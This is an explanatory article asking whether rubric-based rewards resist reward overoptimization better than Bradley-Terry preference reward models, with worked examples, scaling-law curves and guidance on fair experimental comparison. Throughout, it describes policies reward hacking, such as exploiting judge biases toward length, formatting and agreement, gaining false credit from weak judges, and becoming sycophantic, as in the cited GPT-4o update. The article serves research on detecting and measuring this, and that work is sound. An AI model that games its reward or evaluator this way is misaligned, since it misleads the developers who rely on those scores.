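# Do rubric rewards resist overoptimization better than preference reward models?

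## The two kinds of reward and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning is usually one of the last stages in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score responses by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Many other requests can't be checked this way. Wolfe gives creative writing and scientific reasoning as examples in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. People can often tell a good answer from a poor one in these areas, but Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down their preferences as a precise function for an algorithm to optimize.

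Developers therefore train against a proxy reward, a score that only approximates quality. Doing so also saves money. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and had a cheap language model grade all of them. They trusted a stronger model more, but it cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for a check every 20 training steps. A reference reward is a more trusted score used to check the policy (the model under training) but never to train it. Many papers call it the gold reward, although it too only approximates true quality.

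*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When training pushes so hard against a learned score that the true objective suffers, the paper named this overoptimization. In a training run, it is the stage where the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference reward falls. Papers on rubrics often call much the same thing reward hacking.

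OpenAI ran into this kind of problem with an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it. The company shipped the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

### A preference reward model for one prompt

In an invented example, a user asks "How do I thaw a frozen chicken in time for dinner tonight?" and gets two responses. Response A is short. It recommends thawing the chicken in a sealed bag in cold water, changing the water every 30 minutes, and cooking the chicken as soon as it has thawed. It also warns against thawing on the counter. Response B is four times as long, with headings, bullet points and a compliment on the user's planning. It gives the same cold-water and cooking advice and estimates the time needed, but adds that a few hours on the counter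 will also do "if you keep an eye on it". The counter advice is unsafe because bacteria multiply on the outside of the meat while the inside is still frozen.

To build a preference reward model, developers show many such pairs to annotators, who pick the better response in each. They then train a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r$. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and can rank players from the results of their games. It gives the probability that A beats B as

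$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the training loss for a pair is $-\ln P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$.

Suppose the annotator picks A, but the partly trained network scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training changes the network's weights to reduce that loss. If the scores move to 1.3 for A and 0.8 for B, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss drops to 0.47. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

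Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that this formula assumes each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. They also show that reward-model datasets contain very few comparisons per response. A response typically appears in only one, whereas the 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had been compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per model on average. The network therefore has to infer each response's value from features that responses share, rather than from its record of wins.

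### A rubric for the same prompt

A rubric replaces the single learned number with what Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently of one another. Experts sometimes write rubrics, as when 262 physicians produced the 48,562 criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. For training, developers more often have a language model write them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt. Their instructions required yes-or-no criteria that each covered one point, with weights from 1 to 3.

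A second language model, the judge, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. With $V_i = 1$ for a criterion met and 0 for one not met, and $w_i$ for its weight, the rubric reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for the chicken could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a safe method that finishes the same day (cold water or microwave) | 3 | met | met |
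| Warns against thawing on the counter | 3 | met | not met |
| States that the cold water needs changing every 30 minutes | 2 | met | met |
| States that the chicken needs cooking straight after thawing | 2 | met | met |
| Estimates how long thawing takes | 1 | not met | met |

The weights add up to 11. Response A earns 10/11, or 0.91, and response B earns 8/11, or 0.73. The table has no line for length, headings or the compliment, so they don't affect the score if the judge applies the table correctly.

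The judge may wrongly count B's remark about keeping an eye on the chicken as the required warning. B then scores 11/11 and overtakes A. A false credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects.

A perfect judge would not cure everything either. All five lines are presence criteria, which a response meets by including something. A response that covers all five and then recommends hot water to speed things up, which is unsafe too, scores a full 1.0. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general formula that also allows negative weights for undesirable properties:

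$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i V_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1 - V_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Adding "recommends hot water" with a weight of −3 lowers the hot-water response's score to 11/14 (0.79) and raises A's to 13/14 (0.93). But someone has to anticipate that recommendation first, and every weight in the datasets Mahmoud and colleagues trained on was positive.

### From a score to a training curve

The simplest way to optimize either reward is best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the language model, and a larger n means stronger optimization. If A and B were the only samples, best-of-n would keep B under the half-trained preference model above and A under the rubric with a careful judge.

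Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. Most of the rubric work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For example, four responses with rubric rewards of 10/11, 8/11, 6/11 and 4/11 get values of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Because GRPO subtracts the mean, it does not matter that a preference model's scores have no natural zero while a rubric's run from 0 to 1. If every response in a group has the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Zhang and colleagues concede that a rubric can easily give an excellent response and a merely great one the same reward.

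How far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ is a separate quantity, the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence is measured in nats. At 1 nat, the policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting model. Many training set-ups maximize the reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. A training curve plots the proxy and reference rewards against the KL divergence or the number of training steps. Overoptimization begins where the two lines separate and the reference line turns down.

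### What can be wrong in each reward

A preference reward model can go wrong because of its labels. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences that drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and reduce many dimensions to one number. Even a sound label records only which response won. An annotator may have picked A for its warning, but if A was also shorter, the model can lower its loss just as well by learning to favor short answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses this gap between the label and the annotator's reason to explain how reward models copy unwanted tendencies from their labels.

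The training distribution is another weak point. The pairs contain responses that a model wrote before training, and the policy soon writes different ones. Excellent responses are rare among samples from the starting model. Developers can take them from a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a preference model may then learn the stronger model's superficial habits.

That leaves the features the network has learned. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, so length becomes an easy sign of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) identifies bullet lists, jargon and agreement with the user as other such signs. Response B has most of the features such a network would reward.

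A rubric's criteria and weights both need checking. The criteria can be vague or, as with the hot water, missing. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as safety. A rubric can therefore bring back the features it was supposed to exclude. The weights are guesses about importance. An estimate of the thawing time has weight 1 in the table, but a cook with guests arriving in an hour might consider it the most important criterion.

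The judge adds errors of its own. Wolfe lists known biases of language model judges, including higher scores for longer responses and for their own writing, and poor grading of problems they cannot solve. Judges also vary widely in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical prompts, before any training against those judges, and found false-credit rates from 4.4 percent for GPT-5 to 37.1 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

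Finally, the aggregation can fail even when every verdict is right, because no single criterion can veto a response in a weighted average. Response B still scores 0.73 although following it could make someone ill, and covering a few more harmless points would offset the points lost for the bad advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this kind of aggregation as a separate route to reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues accept that the weighted average is not optimal and say they chose it for simplicity. One alternative is to give the judge all the criteria and weights and ask for a single overall score, but this gives up some control over what each criterion contributes.

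### The claim and the doubt

The case for rubrics is that they restrict what can earn reward. Zhang and colleagues call rubric rewards insensitive "by design" to irrelevant aspects of a response. They argue that a rubric can capture what makes a stronger model's answer good without capturing its style, and that explicit criteria make the reward easier to interpret and "harder to game" than a Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues go further and call rubrics structurally superior to rewards that reduce quality to one score.

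One argument for rubric rewards is that their faults are easier to see. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a rubric-based reward to preferences that the Gemma language model had expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages flattery. The fitted reward still favored sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a separate item in the rubric, the researchers could see that it had the wrong sign and correct it. In a preference model, the same fault would be harder to find because it would be somewhere in the network's weights.

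This is a good argument that rubric rewards are easier to repair, but it does not establish that they withstand more optimization. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it was "still unclear if, and how" training on rubrics relieves overoptimization, before presenting experiments in which well-made rubrics delayed it. The survey's theoretical support is weaker. It cites a theorem that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria completely fail to capture, and offers this as a reason why single-score rewards fail. A later chapter correctly cites the theorem as a limit on rubrics instead.

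The doubt is that rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives", as Mahmoud and colleagues put it. Training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may not be what the rubric's author wanted. (Zihao Wang and Yunzhong He, of the data company Scale AI, co-wrote both this paper and *Chasing the Tail*, so the two positions do not come from rival camps.) The written criteria are insensitive by design, but a language model still has to read the response and apply them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. Noise tends to cancel over many responses but bias does not, so a policy can raise its score through the bias term alone by learning what the judge favors. For example, if the judge scores longer responses higher, length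 affects the reward even though no criterion mentions it.

Yang and colleagues add that the same criteria apply at every training step. Many are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit on all of those prompts, regardless of what the answer recommends.

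## Measuring overoptimization and making the comparison fair

Comparing how well two rewards resist overoptimization requires a reference reward, a measure of how hard each run has optimized, and a criterion for resistance based on the curves of reference reward against optimization. Most of this method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured overoptimization of preference reward models in 2022.

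### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference reward. People would be the natural choice, but one reliable estimate of a preference takes many labels, and a curve takes many estimates. The researchers scored pairs of responses with this model and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and graded the results with the 6-billion-parameter model, which cost far less than paying annotators.

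One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a reference score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the reference score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which had the highest scores on both measures. Scores on single prompts jump around like this, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

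The paper plots those averages against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n it computes the divergence with a standard formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $R$ now standing for the gain in reference reward over the starting policy, the curves for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

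The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ controls the bend, and each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (The expression $\alpha/2\beta$ is the peak's position, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

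The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because its slope is infinite at the origin, so it can't hold for the first few updates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's choices as the reference. However, a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

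Larger proxy reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the models grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

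*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists patterns an imperfect proxy can produce besides a rise and a fall, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. It gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n can't make them worse. The damage depends on which responses the errors favor, which the next section covers.

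### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

The 2022 paper found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the peak gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Their argument treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that may move only $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The data impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and a response that appears in none of them has, on average, only average quality. The policy therefore can't beat the best of the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt. If $p$ is the share of all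 responses that are relevant, the two limits together give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit reproduces the early rise in the 2022 curves, where the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The second limit implies that the useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Using less than that budget gives up some improvement, but going far beyond it risks overoptimization.

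To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found each proxy's peak using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0 percent for $\ln M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. These fits strongly support sharply diminishing returns for that proxy but only weakly support the square root. Further tests on the two larger proxies did favor the square root.

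The fit fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, so the 97 to 99 percent in the abstract describes only the noise-free runs. The study involved no human labels or policy training. Its stand-in for reinforcement learning reweights samples from the starting model, which can't produce the kinds of response a policy learns to write over hundreds of updates.

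Even so, the result matters for any comparison with rubrics, because a preference reward model's resistance to overoptimization depends on how much data it was trained on. Going from 5,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 22 percent, while doubling the data from there adds less than 3 percent. A rubric that resists overoptimization better than a preference model trained on a few thousand pairs might not do better than one trained on a few hundred thousand. A rubric has no $M$, so we can't use the rule to predict its resistance.

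### Four meanings of "resists better"

In an invented example using best-of-n, a steep reward follows $R = d(1 - 0.2d)$ and a gentle reward follows $R = d(0.72 - 0.12d)$.

| | Steep reward | Gentle reward |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | $d$ = 2.5 (6.25 nats) | $d$ = 3 (9 nats) |
| Samples needed to reach it | about 1,400 | about 22,000 |
| Height of the peak | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gain at 9 nats | 1.20 | 1.08 |
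| Gain at 16 nats | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fall from the peak to 16 nats | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The gentle reward resists better if that means a later peak or a smaller fall. The steep reward resists better if it means a higher peak. The better final value depends on where the run ends. At 9 nats the steep reward is well past its peak and its policy is getting worse, yet that policy still beats the best one the gentle reward ever produces. The curves cross at $d$ = 3.5, and beyond that point the gentle reward leads. (Best-of-n would need some 24 million samples to reach 16 nats, so the last two rows are arithmetic rather than a practical prospect.)

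The same ambiguity appears in real runs. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on science prompts with full rubrics and another with about half of the criteria dropped at random at every step. Both peaked near step 200, at reference scores of 67.5 percent with full rubrics and 69.8 percent with dropped criteria. By step 600, the scores had fallen by 21.5 and 16.4 points respectively. Dropping criteria raised the peak slightly, reduced the fall and left a higher final score, but did not noticeably delay the peak. On medical prompts, the peaks were almost identical, at 31.2 with full rubrics and 31.5 with dropped criteria, and the averages over steps 400 to 600 were 28.2 and 30.1.

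Which meaning matters depends on whether the developer can grade checkpoints with a trusted reference. A team that can will keep the best checkpoint, so the height of the peak matters most and the later collapse only wastes computing time. Without those grades, a team will probably stop training too late, so it should care more about how far quality falls and how wide the safe range is.

### Choosing a reference reward

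Every reference reward can miss something, and the candidates miss different things.

| Reference reward | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model that supplied the labels or rubrics | Differences between the proxy and its source | Faults of the source |
| A stronger judge or panel with the same rubric | False credit | Missing criteria, poor weights, mistakes that both judges make |
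| An outside benchmark | Gaps in the training rubric, loss of other skills | Anything the benchmark leaves out |
| A comparison without a rubric | Faults for which nobody wrote a criterion | Whether a choice reflects quality or the judge's taste |
| People | Departures from what users want | Faults that annotators overlook |

In the chicken example, a stronger judge using the same rubric would not give the undeserved credit, but it would still give full marks to the answer that recommends hot water. A judge comparing whole answers without a rubric could penalize that advice if it recognized the danger.

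Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their main reference. It picked the winners in the final evaluation, and it also wrote the rubrics and labelled the pairs for the preference model. This isolates the error each reward introduces in copying GPT-4.1's judgments, but any bias GPT-4.1 has toward a certain style affects both training and evaluation. The researchers also scored the medical policies on HealthBench, and the results did not always agree with GPT-4.1's. When they added a stronger model's responses to the preference model's training data, the policy's win rate rose from 26.8 to 30.7 percent, while its HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the added data mostly taught the preference model superficial features that a language model judge favors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note the same limitation in their own work, which can't capture any mismatch between labels and what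 people want.

A stronger judge used as the reference may also be biased. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would move the whole reference curve up or down without changing its shape. If the judge overrates every response by 5 points, the peak still falls at the same step. They therefore don't interpret the size of the gap between their two judges, only whether the curves diverge. This argument fails if the bias changes during training, for example if the stronger judge underrates a format that the policy gradually adopts. They acknowledge this, and separately check which criteria the weaker judge gives too much credit for and how the policy's writing changes.

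Even with the same judge, the choice of grading criteria can change whether training appears to improve a model or make it worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. On the benchmark's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, which the researchers had kept out of training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

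In medicine, comparisons without a rubric supported the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 percent, so one rubric-free judge is a poor basis for a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the answers and told their judge to ignore length. Instructions like this can reduce some biases, but a judge may not follow them.

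Human judgment is the closest reference for what developers care about, but it is also the rarest. In these experiments, a language model rather than a physician applied the HealthBench criteria, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its measure "appropriateness" and makes no claim about clinical usefulness. Human judgment can also be mistaken, since labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want.

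The choice of reference can also favor one type of reward. A reference that checks criteria resembles the rubric reward and tests what the rubric-trained policy was trained to do, while one that picks the better of two answers resembles the labels used to train the preference model. A result that holds under both references, and on a benchmark that neither reward drew on, is much stronger evidence than a large margin under one reference.

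### Why proxy scores and training steps mislead

A preference model's scores have no natural zero, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted every model's scores to make the starting policy average zero, and rescaled them before plotting any curves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also standardizes rewards first, so that two rewards that rank policies identically count as equal. It then compares whole distributions of scores, because averages hide disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training.

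Rescaling doesn't make a rubric reward comparable with a preference score, though, because a rubric reward can't rise above 1, so policies trained on the two have to be compared by the reference reward. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout by Yang and colleagues, the training reward averaged 98 percent over steps 400 to 600. The proxy scores in the 2022 experiments, by contrast, kept climbing roughly in proportion to $d$. A rubric's proxy line can therefore go flat because the policy has almost no points left to gain, and this doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing or that it is safe.

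Comparing by training steps has a similar problem, since the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that language model judges often give the maximum score, which shrinks the differences within a group and weakens the learning signal. If half of the groups tie under a rubric and almost none tie under a preference model, 600 steps against the rubric contain about half as many useful comparisons as 600 steps against the preference model. The rubric may then appear to resist overoptimization for longer only because the policy learned more slowly.

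KL divergence is a better measure than steps, but it does not measure optimization pressure directly. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. Reinforcement learning also reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the 2022 paper warns against using KL divergence to compare methods.

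For best-of-n, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper limit on the true divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also shows that the divergence is smaller than the formula gives when scores are discrete and can tie.

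The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. Suppose half of the starting model's responses earn full marks. With enough samples, best-of-n just picks one of those at random, and the divergence again stays below 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. A preference model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so the formula is roughly right for it. On a chart that uses the formula for both rewards, the rubric's curve would stretch far to the right and appear to survive optimization that never happened. Researchers can avoid this by working from the score levels. If a share $F_j$ of the starting model's responses to a prompt scores at level $j$ or below, and ties break at random, best-of-n returns level $j$ with probability $P_j = F_j^n - F_{j-1}^n$, and the true divergence is

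$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{F_j - F_{j-1}}$$

These difficulties affect the position of a peak much more than its height. Showing that one reward peaks later than another requires a sound horizontal axis. Peak heights can be compared without one, given a common reference and runs long enough to contain both peaks.

### What a fair comparison has to match

- Both policies should train on the same prompts and face the same new prompts in the evaluation. Public datasets overlap, and Yang and colleagues limited one of their tests to the 368 prompts that did not appear in their training data.
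- The same model or the same people should supply the preference labels and the rubrics. The amount of annotation is harder to equate, because one rubric and one comparison differ in cost and in the information they carry. Reporting the cost of each, and testing the preference model at several data sizes, would show whether it had simply received too little data.
- The judge and the preference model should be of similar size and use similar computing power. Larger preference models overoptimize less, so a strong judge could win on size alone. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set GPT-4.1-mini as the judge against a preference model with 8 billion parameters. A useful control is to have the same judge give one overall score without any criteria, which separates the contribution of the rubric from that of the judge.
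- Both runs should start from the same policy. A stronger starting model has less to gain, and this changes the height of the curve even when the peak stays in the same place.
- Optimization pressure includes the algorithm, the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and any KL penalty. In the 2022 experiments a KL penalty acted much like stopping early, so a penalty in only one run could pass for resistance. The share of tied groups belongs in the report along with the KL divergence.
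- Researchers should fix the stopping rule before they see the results, and both runs must go on long enough for the reference reward to turn. Yang and colleagues gave all their runs 600 steps and averaged over the same final window. Anyone who reports the best checkpoint instead should choose it on one set of prompts and score it on another, or lucky fluctuations will inflate the peak.
- Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. Over three seeds, the 66 percent preference for the untrained medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came with a spread of 13 points in either direction, which is wider than many of the differences that studies report between methods.

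## Why errors among the best responses matter most

Two proxies can agree with the reference reward on the same share of pairs and still produce very different training curves, because it matters which pairs they get wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue from theory that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm, and they designed their rubrics around this idea. The theory covers any proxy reward, so it implies that a rubric has to judge the best responses accurately to resist overoptimization longer than a preference model.

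### The map from true reward to proxy reward

The analysis starts from the usual objective of reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this exactly is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This exponential tilt of the starting policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward $r$. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor for a response that scores 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one that scores 0.5.

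Zhang and colleagues describe the proxy's errors with a function $f$ that turns the true reward $r^*$ into the proxy reward, so $r = f(r^*)$. A perfect proxy has $f(r^*) = r^*$. Their Theorem 1 then makes two assumptions:

- The true rewards of the starting policy's responses have a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In effect, $r^*$ is a percentile, so a response with a true reward of 0.9 is better than 90 percent of what the starting policy writes for that prompt. This is a natural scale because, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* points out, preferences reveal the order of responses but not the distances between them. It also makes the mean true reward equal to the win rate against the starting policy.
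- The proxy rewards have the same uniform distribution. The proxy may put responses in the wrong order, but it may not bunch them together.

Under these assumptions, the tilt multiplies the probability of a response at proxy percentile $u$ by

$$t(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

and the KL divergence and the mean true reward of the tilted policy are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 t(u)\,\ln t(u)\, du \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[r^*] = \int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, t(u)\, du$$

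Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of the response that the proxy places at percentile $u$. The function $f$ does not appear in the formula for the KL divergence, so every proxy of this type produces the same KL divergence at a given $\beta$. (For $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, it is almost exactly $\ln(1/\beta) - 1$ nats.) We can therefore compare two proxies fairly at the same $\beta$, and any difference between them appears in the mean true reward. The factor $t(u)$ gives the top percentiles far more weight than the rest.

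### Reversing the top 10 percent

Suppose a proxy ranks the lower 90 percent of responses correctly but reverses the best 10 percent, so that $f(r^*) = 1.9 - r^*$ above 0.9. The best response then gets a proxy reward of 0.9, while one that is barely in the top 10 percent gets nearly 1. A second proxy ranks the best 10 percent correctly and reverses everything below. The figures in this table are calculated from the theorem, not measured in experiments.

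| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of responses from the proxy's top 10% | Mean true reward, perfect proxy | Best 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
| 1/30 | 2.40 | 95% | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | over 99.9% | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |

At 1.30 nats, reversing the best responses lowers the true reward by only 0.010, which a developer would probably not notice. By 3.61 nats the loss has grown to 0.080. The true reward peaks at about 2.3 nats, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Reversing only the worst 10 percent lowers the true reward by about a millionth at 1.30 nats and by even less after that, because the tilted policy hardly ever produces those responses.

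Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training well. They calculate that the win rate is close to optimal if the proxy ranks the best 40 percent correctly, however badly it ranks the rest. The table supports this for long runs but not for short ones. Early in training, a reward mainly has to separate poor responses from decent ones, so at 1.30 nats the proxy that ranks only the best 10 percent correctly does much worse than the one that misranks only the best 10 percent. The two perform equally well at about 2.4 nats.

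The paper's description of the win rate as collapsing is also too strong for this example. If the proxy reverses the order of the best 10 percent of responses, the true reward stays at or above 0.90 at high KL divergence, because the policy settles on responses at the 90th percentile. The true reward would fall back to its starting value of 0.5 only if the proxy reversed the entire top half.

A more serious limitation is that $f$ gives equally good responses the same score. A preference model that favors length doesn't do this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats a proxy as a true part plus a spurious part, and this 2026 paper shows that the extra distortion depends on how the spurious part varies among responses of equal true quality. For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, allow for such variation by replacing $f^{-1}(u)$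 with $Q(u)$, the average true reward of the responses at proxy percentile $u$. The expected true reward of the selected response is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

They prove that $V$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. The weight $n u^{n-1}$ is again largest for the responses with the highest proxy scores. At $n = 64$, nearly half of the selected responses have proxy scores above the 99th percentile.

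They also simulated a case that reversing the top 10 percent doesn't capture, in which the proxy's errors were larger for poor responses than for good ones. Some poor responses got very high scores by luck and filled the top of the ranking. Best-of-n with 512 samples then did worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where the true reward declined, the proxy still ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly. So a proxy can rank most pairs correctly and still put a poor response at the top.

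### When the best responses tie

A rubric often fails to rank its best responses. Chen and colleagues note that yes-or-no criteria separate poor responses from acceptable ones but are less able to separate good from excellent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge groups of eight responses to the same prompt and measured how often pairs tied. When the score was the usual weighted share of criteria met, 5.8 percent of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6 percent on science prompts. Across their datasets and policies, between 52 and 80 percent of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group, so those criteria could not affect the group's ranking. The tie rates cover pairs of any quality, and ties could be more common among the best responses.

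A tie breaks the theorem's second assumption, but we can calculate its effect directly. If the best 10 percent of responses all get the same top score, then as $\beta$ shrinks, the tilted policy moves its probability onto those responses without changing their relative probabilities. Each one ends up ten times as probable as at the start, so the policy stops at a distance of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, from where it began. Its mean true reward is 0.95, the average of the top 10 percent. With a perfect proxy, the mean would be 0.963 at the same distance and would keep rising as $\beta$ shrank further.

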